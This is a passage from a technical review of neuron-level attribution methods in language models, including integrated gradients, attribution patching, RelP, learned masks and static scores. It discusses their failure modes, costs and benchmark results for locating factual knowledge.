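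Scaling one layer inside a network is probably easier, because everything before that layer stays unchanged. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) integrates over the activations of a single layer in image classifiers and reports that 20 steps give almost the same values and ranking as 300. Silencing each of BERT's feed-forward layers once would show whether this also holds there, because it gives the totals that the scores should add up to. This check takes 12 extra runs per prompt, compared with 240 forward and backward passes for the scores themselves.

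### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Even with enough steps, a small change in the input can change the scores a lot. Lundstrom and colleagues describe sharp fluctuations of the gradient as the usual explanation for noisy attributions, and they identify a common class of functions for which the scores can be hypersensitive to the input. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ gets all the credit at (1, 0.99), but $x_2$ gets all of it at (0.99, 1). BERT's functions are smooth, so its scores don't jump like this, but they can still change steeply. Two wordings that produce nearly the same activations might therefore give different neurons the top score.

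The trouble mostly comes from the rest of the network, not from the component under study. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine attribution patching, which multiplies one gradient by the change in activation. For a single neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, the leading error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P''\,\delta^2$$

where $P''$ is the curvature of the output as a function of that activation. In the earlier example of ten neurons that jointly make "Dublin" very likely, activation times gradient gives each neuron 0.027, although removing it lowers the probability by 0.036. The curvature term accounts for 0.007 of the missing 0.009.

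Zhang and Wang compared this network-wide curvature with the curvature of the component's own activation function. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than the errors without correction.

Dai and colleagues measure neurons after GELU, so its curvature doesn't affect the calculation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) do the same in *AtP* because it brings the output closer to a linear function of the neuron. However, Zhang and Wang's evidence suggests that most of the curvature comes later, in attention, normalization and the other feed-forward blocks.

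### Saturated attention

Attention uses a softmax to set how much information it takes from each token. When only one token's match score changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of that score, so a single gradient is unreliable at the sigmoid's flat ends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer-3 neuron at the blank raises the attention score for "Ireland" in a later layer from −4 to 8. The attention weight on "Ireland" rises by 0.98, from 0.02 to almost 1. But the gradient at 8 is only 0.0003, so activation times gradient gives the neuron a score of just 0.004. Multiplying the activation by the average of 20 gradients taken between −4 and 8 gives about 0.98.

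Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, then replaced individual activations with their values on the same prompt about Beijing. When they ranked the parts of attention by effect, attribution patching placed many queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to find matches, far from their true rank. Replacing many of the important ones that the method missed changed an attention weight a lot. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the steps after it, removed most of these errors.

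The outputs of neurons help form the queries and keys of later layers. A neuron in a low layer therefore has many saturated attention weights between it and the answer, while one in the top layer has none. Integration considerably reduces the resulting bias against low layers, but it can still miss a narrow transition that falls between two steps.

### Division by a changing number

Layer normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size, so a neuron that adds to the vector also changes the divisor. For example, suppose a vector has two entries and the divisor is its length. A neuron contributes 3 to the first entry, which favours "Dublin", and the rest of the network contributes 4 to the second, which is unrelated to Dublin. The length is 5, so the normalized entries are 0.6 and 0.8.

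| Contribution | Effect of removing it on the "Dublin" entry | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's 3 | falls from 0.6 to 0 | 0.384 |
| The other 4 | rises from 0.6 to 1 | −0.384 |

The gradient undervalues the neuron because a small increase in its activation also raises the divisor, which offsets part of the gain. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 3 corrects this, and a 20-step approximation gives 0.59.

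The two gradient scores in the table cancel because the gradient in the direction of the whole vector must be zero. Multiplying that vector by 2, for example, leaves the normalized vector unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that activation times gradient doesn't conserve the total score across either layer normalization or attention.

The other contribution's negative score reflects a real effect, though, because removing that contribution would raise the "Dublin" entry to 1. A neuron can thus affect an answer by making the whole vector longer, even if it adds nothing for or against that answer, and an exact score includes this effect.

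### Activations that no sentence produces

Many points along a path from the baseline may be states that no real sentence produces. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, examined a path on which all token vectors in a prompt rise from zero together. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients were largest near the baseline, where the input hardly resembled language. These gradients were concentrated on the first tokens of the prompt, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks, the tendency of models to attend heavily to early tokens regardless of their content. Further along, words such as "and" often got the highest values. As a result, the scores hid the influence of "Columbia" on the prediction that a person was "liberal", which a single gradient at the real input had picked out.

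The researchers also compared integrated gradients with input times gradient on six models and two datasets, by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how much less likely the correct next word became. Integrated gradients with 20 steps did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equally well in five, and better in one. When the researchers replaced deleted words with padding tokens instead of zeros, the disadvantage remained in the Llama models but disappeared in the Gemma models, so it depends partly on the test.

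Layer normalization probably contributes to the large gradients. If both entries in the example above rise from zero together, the vector is $(3\alpha, 4\alpha)$, and its normalized form is the same for every $\alpha$ above zero, but the gradient is proportional to $1/\alpha$. A 20-step sum gives scores of 1.38 and −1.38, and the first step contributes 28% of each. With 1,000 steps the scores are 2.87 and −2.87, and they keep growing as steps are added because the integral is infinite. Real models add a small constant to the divisor, which limits this growth but doesn't remove it.

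This extreme case doesn't arise when a program scales only one layer's neurons. The residual stream keeps its normal contents, so the vector in the example is $(3\alpha, 4)$. Its length never comes near zero, and the gradient changes by only a factor of two along the path. The other tokens also keep their normal vectors, so the prompt as a whole still resembles language throughout. A layer that supplies most of the vector's length would be more susceptible to the problem.

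The whole-layer path scales all 3,072 neurons together, and setting them all to half strength may create a combination of activations that no sentence produces. If the model behaves oddly at, say, $\alpha = 0.3$, credit can therefore move from one neuron to another without violating completeness.

The one-neuron path avoids all of these estimation problems, because running the model twice and subtracting the results gives its exact score. The remaining problems come from the choice of zero as the starting value, the response of later layers, competition between words, and everything that happens at positions other than the blank.

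### Zero is not always neutral

Zero is a natural reference for a neuron that is inactive in most sentences, but it is an unusual state for one that is active almost everywhere, like the seven GPT-2 neurons that Balogh found active on at least 79% of tokens. The score for such a neuron includes everything the neuron normally does.

The next table gives one-neuron scores for two invented neurons. Both have an activation of 3 on the prompt about Ireland, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the score of "Dublin" before softmax. The steady neuron has an average activation of 2.9 over ordinary text and an activation of 3.2 when the prompt is about France instead of Ireland. The selective neuron averages 0.1 over ordinary text and has an activation of 0 on the France prompt.

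| Baseline | Steady neuron | Selective neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.005 | 0.144 |
| Prompt about France | −0.010 | 0.149 |

A baseline of zero can't distinguish them. The other two baselines show that the steady neuron has little to do with Ireland in particular, though the model may still need it to produce any answer.

An average activation used as the baseline can also be a value that never occurs, for example if a neuron is at 0 in half of all sentences and at 3 in the rest. Kramár and colleagues use only values from a second prompt, which rules out activations that the model never produces. But the scores then depend on which prompt the researcher picks, since a prompt about Ireland's largest river would give a different baseline from the one about France. Lundstrom and colleagues list methods for images that average the scores over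 many baselines drawn from the training data. The equivalent for neurons would be to use their activations in many sentences as baselines and average the resulting scores.

The baseline should also match the test that follows. Arora and colleagues compute their scores with a zero baseline, but their main evaluation replaces the neurons outside the selected set with their averages. For the steady neuron, the score of 0.149 would predict a large loss, but replacing the neuron with its average would cause a loss of only 0.005.

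### Later layers can hide a neuron's effect

A neuron's indirect effect through later layers can work against its direct contribution to the answer. If someone removes a neuron that supports "Dublin", a later layer may support "Dublin" more strongly or stop suppressing it. Researchers call this self-repair.

Kramár and colleagues measured such cancellation for neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. They held later layers fixed to get a neuron's direct effect, then divided it by its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For two of the important neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low, it was 5.35 and 12.2. At a ratio of 12.2, later layers cancelled about 92% of the direct effect, or overshot it by about 8% if the total had the opposite sign. (A third badly ranked neuron had no direct effect at all, so any cancellation must have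 been between indirect routes.)

A neuron's total effect is hard to estimate when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.92, for a total of 0.08. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 8%, the estimated total is 0.006, and a neuron with a moderate effect appears to have almost none. An exact one-neuron score avoids this error.

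The exact score is still only 0.08. This correctly predicts the effect of removing the neuron, but it is a poor guide to where the model forms its answer, because the neuron's own contribution is more than ten times as large. The degenerate neurons that Chen and colleagues looked for affect the scores similarly, though the backup may be in the same layer. Attention can also compensate, because its weights sum to one, so other tokens gain whatever weight one token loses. Zhang and Wang list this redistribution among the known sources of bias in gradient-based localization.

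Self-repair also biases the scores toward the top layers. A neuron in BERT's layer 3 has nine later layers that could compensate for its removal, while one in layer 12 has none. If two neurons make equal direct contributions, the one in the later layer will tend to get the higher score.

Cancellation depended heavily on the prompt in these experiments, and averaging over many prompts reduced the problem. Using several wordings, as Dai and colleagues do, should therefore help, but their selection rule doesn't average the scores. If self-repair hides a neuron on a third of the prompts, that neuron can miss the 70% requirement, however high it scores on the rest.

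Kramár and colleagues point out that false positives are easy to find by ablating each neuron on a short list. To detect missed neurons, which is harder, they propose replacing the activations of random subsets of unlisted neurons, then comparing the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with the average effect of those that don't. With enough subsets, this gives an upper bound on the effect of any neuron still missing. It wouldn't reveal a neuron whose effect later layers cancel almost completely, since the test also measures total effects.

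### Credit for suppressing other words

Softmax normalizes over all words, so a neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" just by lowering the logits of other words. Suppose that without a certain neuron the model gives "Dublin" 0.45, "Cork" 0.45 and all other words 0.10. If the neuron lowers the logit of "Cork" by 0.6 and changes nothing else, the probability of "Dublin" rises to 0.565. The neuron's attribution score is then 0.115, not far below the 0.149 for a neuron that only adds 0.6 to the logit of "Dublin".

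The score is correct, because removing the neuron would make "Dublin" less likely. But the neuron might make "Cork" less likely whenever it is a candidate, including in sentences where "Cork" is the right answer. Another neuron might make "the" and "a" less likely wherever a name should follow, and so score highly for thousands of facts, however they are worded.

Recording the change in each word's score before softmax separates these cases. For the neuron that suppresses "Cork", the score of "Dublin" doesn't change. This takes no extra runs if one is already ablating the neuron.

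### Other positions and attention heads

Dai and colleagues score neuron activations only at the blank. In a nine-token prompt, BERT-base has 331,776 neuron activations, and the method leaves 294,912 of them unscored. It also doesn't score the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information between positions.

Much of the recall of a fact seems to happen at the tokens that name its subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name's embeddings and then restores selected activations inside the model. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the early and middle layers recovered much of the correct answer's probability, mainly at the last token of the name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described a sequence that fits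 this result. Feed-forward blocks first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the name, and attention in higher layers then extracts the relevant one at the position of the prediction.

Those experiments used next-word models, and BERT, which uses context from both directions, might work differently. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) provides closer evidence. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks and, like BERT, use the words on both sides. Park and Jo traced facts in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and in two comparable next-word models from the Llama and Qwen families.

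All four models had two important sites:

- **An early site** at the last token of the name, in early to middle layers, mostly in feed-forward blocks.
- **A late site** where the answer appears, in upper layers, mostly in attention.

The early site was weaker and more spread out in the fill-in-the-blank models, even for facts on which both kinds of model were equally confident. Causal tracing is also biased: because it damages the name, it tends to find places that carry information about the name. And since the researchers restored several neighbouring layers at once, the results don't identify individual neurons. But Park and Jo found the same early site by disabling feed-forward blocks and by multiplying activations by gradients, so a gradient-based score can find it when computed at the name's position.

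The method scores neurons only at the blank, which helps explain why Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. The vector at the blank starts out the same for every fact, apart from its position in the sentence, and attention has to bring in information about Ireland before a neuron there can respond to it. Neurons in the lowest layers may instead help express the fact at the word "Ireland", where they aren't scored. By the time the blank contains enough information to favour "Dublin", few layers are left. Self-repair and saturated attention further lower the scores of early neurons.

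The suppression test showed that the top-layer neurons affect the answer. But the high-scoring neurons were found mostly in the top layers when only the blank was scored, which doesn't show that BERT retrieves facts in those layers. Scoring every position would give a fairer map. Scaling a layer's neurons at all positions together would take no more passes than scaling them at the blank alone, although each neuron's score would then also depend on what happens at the other words.

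### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Researchers often want to predict what happens if they change a neuron in some other way than setting it to zero, for example by amplifying it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that scores like these can't guarantee such predictions. They make two main assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value are.
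- The model can be any function from a moderately rich class, which neural networks easily satisfy.

An input's score can be used to infer how the model behaves when that input changes, such as whether a small increase raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for a complete and linear method, a rule based on the scores can fail to beat random guessing at this. The comparison adds the rule's success rate in cases where the output rises to its success rate in cases where it doesn't, and random guessing gives a total of 1.

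Completeness is enough to show why in the case of one neuron. Let $w$ be the neuron's activation, with a normal value of 1, and consider two possible functions for how much it changes the probability of "Dublin":

$$f(w) = 0.15\,w, \qquad g(w) = 0.45\,w - 0.30\,w^2$$

| Activation | Change under $f$ | Change under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (normal) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1.1 | 0.165 | 0.132 |
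| 2 | 0.300 | −0.300 |

The score is 0.15 for both functions, but a slight increase from the normal value makes "Dublin" more likely under $f$ and less likely under $g$. Doubling the activation also has opposite effects under the two functions. The score alone therefore doesn't determine which function the network contains. With many neurons, even more functions can share the same scores, because they can also differ in how the neurons combine, as the toy cases with two neurons showed.

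The theorems concern a model's inputs, but they can be extended to neurons. The part of BERT above a given layer is a function of that layer's neurons, and whole-layer scores are complete and linear for that function. The argument therefore applies to neurons as long as this part of the network can take enough different forms.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the scores fail on BERT. Trained networks may behave more like $f$ than $g$, and doubling the listed neurons' activations in BERT did raise the answer's probability by an average of 31%. But Dai and colleagues had to run the model to learn this, and it may not hold for another network or another kind of change. The theorems also don't contradict the one prediction that a one-neuron score guarantees, the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero.

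Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the question, then answer it by evaluating the model repeatedly. This takes very little computation for a short list of neurons. For example, testing each of four neurons at five activation levels takes 20 forward passes per prompt.

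## Comparison with other ways of ranking neurons

Integrated gradients is one of several methods for ranking neurons by their effect on an answer. These methods require different amounts of computation. They also measure different things, so two accurate methods can rank different neurons highest.

### Ablating every neuron

Ablating BERT-base's neurons one at a time takes 36,864 extra runs per prompt. It gives the exact effect of removing each neuron alone, but misses neurons that compensate for each other's removal. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for larger components (whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks). The study replaced one component's activation at a time with its value on a second prompt, ranked the components by the effect, and measured how much of the model's behaviour the top-ranked ones preserved. Rankings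 from integrated gradients did slightly better on average and took 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes per task, while the replacement method took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes. Exact scores for individual components are evidently not enough to choose a good set, a conclusion also supported by Chang and colleagues' memorization test.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a single gradient, so with a baseline of zero it is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' sum with one step instead of 20. One backward pass scores every neuron in every layer, but the estimate fails wherever the output has levelled off.

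Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this method to score every feed-forward neuron in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task had pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as two sums that differ in one number. Because the score is only a linear approximation, they then tested the top 0.1% of neurons for each task by replacing their activations with those from the paired prompts. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9% on average, compared with 2.5% in other domains.

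Removing neurons from another domain is a stricter control than removing random neurons, because the other domain's neurons also scored highly for their own domain. Removing a neuron that is necessary for every task would have lowered accuracy in all four domains. The separation was weaker in some domains than in others. Removing the neurons for social reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.9% within their domain and 2.0% outside it. None of the domains is factual recall, and a domain is much broader than one fact about Ireland.

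### RelP

RelP also takes one backward pass, but it simplifies the network before computing the gradient. After a normal forward pass, it freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization, and the multiplier that Swish or GELU applies to its input. The remaining computation is linear, except for the products inside gated neurons. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Jafari and colleagues, adopted their name for it, and were the first to use it on individual neurons.

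In a linear function, an input times its gradient is that input's contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. Integration would give the same numbers because the gradient is constant. Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two factors. Suppose a neuron's gate is 2 after Swish and its plain projection is 3, so its activation is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for the gate and 6 for the projection, a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so each factor gets 3 and the total is 6.

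Freezing the divisor corrects one error in the earlier normalization example. The neuron that contributes 3 to a vector of length 5 now scores 3/5, or 0.6, which matches the effect of removing it. But the rest of the network now scores zero, although removing it would raise the "Dublin" entry.

Freezing attention causes a more serious problem. RelP gives a neuron credit for information that attention carries, but not for changing which tokens the model attends to. The layer-3 neuron described earlier, which directed a later layer's attention to "Ireland", would get no credit for doing so, although integration gave it nearly full credit.

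RelP's scores also add up to the logit under study, whereas the whole-layer path's scores add up to the effect of silencing the layer. RelP's total holds at a given depth if the baseline is zero, there are no bias terms, and the sum includes whatever the residual stream carries past the neurons. A RelP score is therefore a share of the final logit in a simplified network, and it doesn't predict the effect of an ablation.

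### Learned masks

A learned mask has one trainable multiplier per neuron, as in the two trained methods that Chang and colleagues tested. Training all the multipliers together can take account of backup, but the researcher has to choose how strongly to penalize neurons left on. The method in *Matryoshka Attribution*, called MAttr, avoids this by drawing a random budget $k$ at each training step. If $s_i$ is the score of component $i$, its mask value is

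$$\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

The number $c_k$ shifts all the scores equally so that the mask values add up to the budget. The activation of component $i$ is then $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the second prompt. Training with many budgets produces one ranking that works for lists of any length, and a short list is always contained in a longer one.

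Integrated gradients is roughly the first step of this training. All scores start at zero, so in the first step every component has the same mask value, $t = k/N$ for $N$ components. Averaged over budgets, the first step of plain gradient descent gives scores proportional to integrated gradients minus their mean, with points along the path weighted by $6t(1-t)$, which gives the most weight to the middle of the path and almost none to the ends. Later steps correct the scores for interactions between components.

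### Reading a neuron's push from its weights

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid both gradients and repeated runs. Their method is "static": it uses the model's weights and the activations from one normal run. If $x$ is the residual stream just before a feed-forward block adds its output, a neuron with activation $m$ and value vector $v$ gets the score

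$$\log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

for the answer word $w$. To compute these probabilities, the program applies the model's output matrix directly to the vector, as if the network ended there. The score includes competition from other words, unlike a simple dot product with the answer's vector. It also adds the neuron to the state before the block, while ablation removes it from the state after the block, so other neurons in the same layer can't make its effect look small.

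Neurons that score highly this way are "value neurons", which promote the answer directly. Earlier "query neurons" activate them. To find query neurons, Yu and Ananiadou take the inner product of each earlier neuron's output vector with the value neuron's key. A large product means that the earlier neuron helps activate the value neuron.

They tested the method on TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all with the right answer already among the model's top ten predictions. For each sentence and each method, they set the parameters of the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero. Lower values in the table mean that the method found neurons that matter more. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right answer comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on.

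| Neurons removed, ranked by | GPT2-large: reciprocal rank | Probability | Log-probability | Llama-7B: reciprocal rank | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Increase in log-probability | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Increase in probability | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
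| Log-probability from the neuron alone | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Activation size × answer's inverse rank | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
| Answer's inverse rank | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
| Length of value vector | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Activation size × length | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
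| Activation size | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

Yu and Ananiadou's proposed score ranks first on all three measures in both models, although its lead over the next two methods is small in GPT2-large. Removing the most active neurons slightly raised the average probability of the right answer, which confirms that activation alone is a weak baseline. All seven methods compared with the proposed score are static. Integrated gradients was not among them, and Yu and Ananiadou leave the comparison with gradient-based methods to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether their score or integrated gradients is better at finding the neurons that express a fact.

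For capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of the top 100 feed-forward neurons add up to 6.3, which is only 8% of the 77.6 total for all positive scores. The top 100 seem to account for everything when compared with the sum of all scores, 5.1, but that sum is small because the scores of thousands of other neurons nearly cancel each other out.

Query neurons mattered too. Removing 1,000 of them in shallow layers cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both models, while removing random neurons cut it by 1.1%. Across the Llama-7B sentences about capitals, 18 value neurons but only one query neuron ranked in the top 300 in more than half the sentences. Value neurons may therefore be shared across answers of the same type, while query neurons may depend more on the particular question. One value neuron in GPT2-large promotes "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and several other countries, so it is very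 unlikely to hold a fact about Ireland alone.

### Costs for one layer

The next table shows the computation needed to score one BERT-base layer of 3,072 neurons on one prompt, with a baseline of zero. The last column uses the earlier invented example of ten neurons that each add 0.6 to the logit of "Dublin".

| Method | Forward + backward passes, one layer | All 12 layers | Score of each of the ten neurons |
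|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each neuron | 3,073 + 0 | 36,865 + 0 | 0.036 |
| Integrated gradients, one-neuron path, 20 steps | 61,441 + 61,440 | 737,281 + 737,280 | 0.036 |
| Integrated gradients, whole-layer path, 20 steps | 21 + 20 | 241 + 240 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.027 |
| RelP | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 0.60 (logit) |
| Static method | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0.56 (log-probability) |
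| Learned mask (MAttr's setting for neurons) | 5,000 + 5,000 | the same | a ranking only |

The mask method spreads its passes over the many prompts in a task, so it can need much less computation per prompt. The static method needs no further runs of the network, but it computes a softmax over the vocabulary for every neuron.

If a forward and backward pass together take 6 milliseconds, as estimated earlier, whole-layer integrated gradients takes about an eighth of a second for this layer. A forward pass alone might take 2 milliseconds, so ablating every neuron in the layer one at a time would take about 6 seconds, or 75 seconds for all 12 layers. Exact one-neuron scores are therefore practical for a model as small as BERT, but larger models have many more neurons and each run takes far longer.

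### Neurons for subject-verb agreement

The most direct comparison of RelP with integrated gradients on neurons uses a subject-verb agreement task. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers" and measured the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. For each of four sentence templates, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the ranking on 40 others. They replaced every neuron outside the selected set with its average activation and measured how much of the logit difference remained (faithfulness). They also ran the test replacing only the selected neurons. In both tests, they counted a neuron separately at each token.

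With integrated gradients, preserving the behaviour equally well took about 100 times fewer neurons than entries of the block's output vector. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles. Multiplying by $W_2$ then mixes the neurons' contributions, so individual entries of the output don't have such roles.

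RelP needed even fewer neurons, reaching near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 in one backward pass. It beat integrated gradients with 10 passes in almost all settings. The advantage remained when the researchers removed the second prompt and used a baseline of zero, as Dai and colleagues do.

Scoring every token also separated two kinds of neuron. For openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was plural. At "cars", just before the verb, the high-scoring neurons were mostly in late layers and had more to do with the verb form. Scoring only the last token would have missed the first kind.

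Freezing attention may do little harm on this task, because a model can attend to the same noun whether it is singular or plural. RelP's advantage might disappear on tasks where the answer depends on which tokens the model attends to.

### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers a wider range of tasks: working out which of two people received something, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and science questions in an easy and a hard set. It ranks attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them, instead of neurons. One of its measures averages the distance between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1 over sets of different sizes, so lower scores are better. Arora and colleagues report these averages for Llama 3.1:

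| Method | What it ranks | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | connections | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, interpolated inputs | connections | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, interpolated activations | connections | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, interpolated inputs | components | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | components | 0.45 |
| Random order | | 0.74 |

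Attribution patching matches RelP to two decimal places, though Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method. Integration didn't help with connections, and the version closest to Dai and colleagues' method, which interpolates activations, did worst of the four. Nearly all of its disadvantage comes from the science questions, where it scored 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.01 or below on the first two tasks. For components, which are closer to neurons than connections are, integrated gradients did slightly better than a single gradient.

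A different MIB measure reverses the order of RelP and integrated gradients. It averages faithfulness itself, so higher scores are better and a random order gets about 0.25. *Matryoshka Attribution* gives validation results for components, averaged over 12 combinations of task and model:

| Method | Backward passes per task | Average faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 |
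| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 | 1.29 |
| Integrated gradients, one random point per example | 100–1,000 | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 3,000 | 1.35 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 3,000 | 1.48 |
| MAttr (learned mask) | 500 | 2.06 |

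Ten integration steps worked clearly better than five, but 30 worked no better than 10. Using a single random point on the path for each example worked as well as 10 steps, because the points from hundreds of examples together cover the whole path. This wouldn't work as well for one fact with nine prompts, because it would give only nine points.

On the task of identifying who received something, RelP ranked neurons no better than random order in GPT-2 and Qwen (0.25 each), while integrated gradients with 10 steps scored 1.54 and 1.37. This is likely because RelP treats the attention weights as fixed. AttnLRP uses similar rules but also credits neurons for their effect on the attention weights, and it matched integrated gradients with a single pass. The way credit passes through attention matters too, since letting ordinary gradients through the attention weights raised RelP's average only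 to 0.85 and lowered its score on some tasks.

### Do learned masks really win?

MAttr's average of 2.06 is well ahead of the others, and it also beat every other method on average in the test results. Without learning, MAttr scored 1.33, almost the same as integrated gradients, so its lead comes from the learning.

The measure favours MAttr, though, because MAttr trains on the same logit difference that the test measures, over the same range of set sizes. A faithfulness of 2 means that the selected components favour the right answer twice as strongly as the complete model does, which is possible because the selection leaves out components that work against the answer. On the measure that penalizes any distance from 1, an average of 2.06 implies a score of at least 1.06, worse than the 0.74 for random order in the other table, though this comparison is rough because those figures are for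 connections in one model. For "Dublin", such a mask would select the neurons that could make the answer most probable, which may not be the ones that best reproduce BERT's normal behaviour.

*Matryoshka Attribution* acknowledges that the average can exceed 1 and that large sets dominate it. It therefore adds a second measure, compactness, which is based on whether the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. On compactness, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the units. DBM and Node Pruning, each trained for one set size, did worse than even attribution patching. Compactness is the more relevant measure for facts because a list of knowledge neurons is supposed to be short, and integrated gradients does well by this measure.

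Masks can also be hard to train on neurons. MAttr did worse than integrated gradients on compactness for several arithmetic tasks until the researchers changed an optimizer constant from its default by a factor of a million.

### From Dallas to Austin

The tasks on grammar, arithmetic and working out who received something don't test factual recall, and the science questions test knowledge only through multiple choice. The closest case to the fact about Ireland is Arora and colleagues' experiment, which gives Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin.

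They scored neurons with RelP and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits, after excluding 12 neurons by hand. For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which another model had written, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state, as one would expect if they represent the intermediate step. The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found using learned features in another model.

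Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions by scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal activation. Because this worked for most states, the neuron is specific to the relation rather than to one fact. The "say Austin" group isn't clearly specific to the fact either, since one of its three neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'".

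The experiment shows that a gradient-based ranking can find neurons with understandable roles in recalling a fact. But the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons based on their descriptions and picked the scaling factor for each group, and both choices make a clear result more likely. They also didn't run integrated gradients on these questions, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better at finding such neurons.

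### Single neurons or learned features?

All these methods can also rank the features of sparse autoencoders, and the evidence conflicts on whether features or neurons are the better unit. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues found that removing features lowered the probability of factual answers in Gemma-2 about 1.9 times as much as removing neurons. Arora and colleagues found that subject-verb agreement required somewhat larger sets of neurons than of features when they used integrated gradients, but that RelP closed this gap. They also found neurons competitive with features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the two models Chen and colleagues used, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement.

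The two studies used different tasks and took their features from different parts of the network. Chen and colleagues' features come from the residual stream after the feed-forward block, which contains the output of every earlier layer and of attention. Removing a "Dublin" feature there can remove all the accumulated support for "Dublin", whereas removing a neuron removes only what that neuron added. A larger drop is therefore expected and doesn't show that features locate the fact more precisely. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features of the feed-forward block's own output, so both units covered the same part of the network.

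Neurons also have practical advantages, since they exist in every model without extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Features may be more useful for understanding what a unit represents, even when a set of them is no smaller.

### Choosing a method

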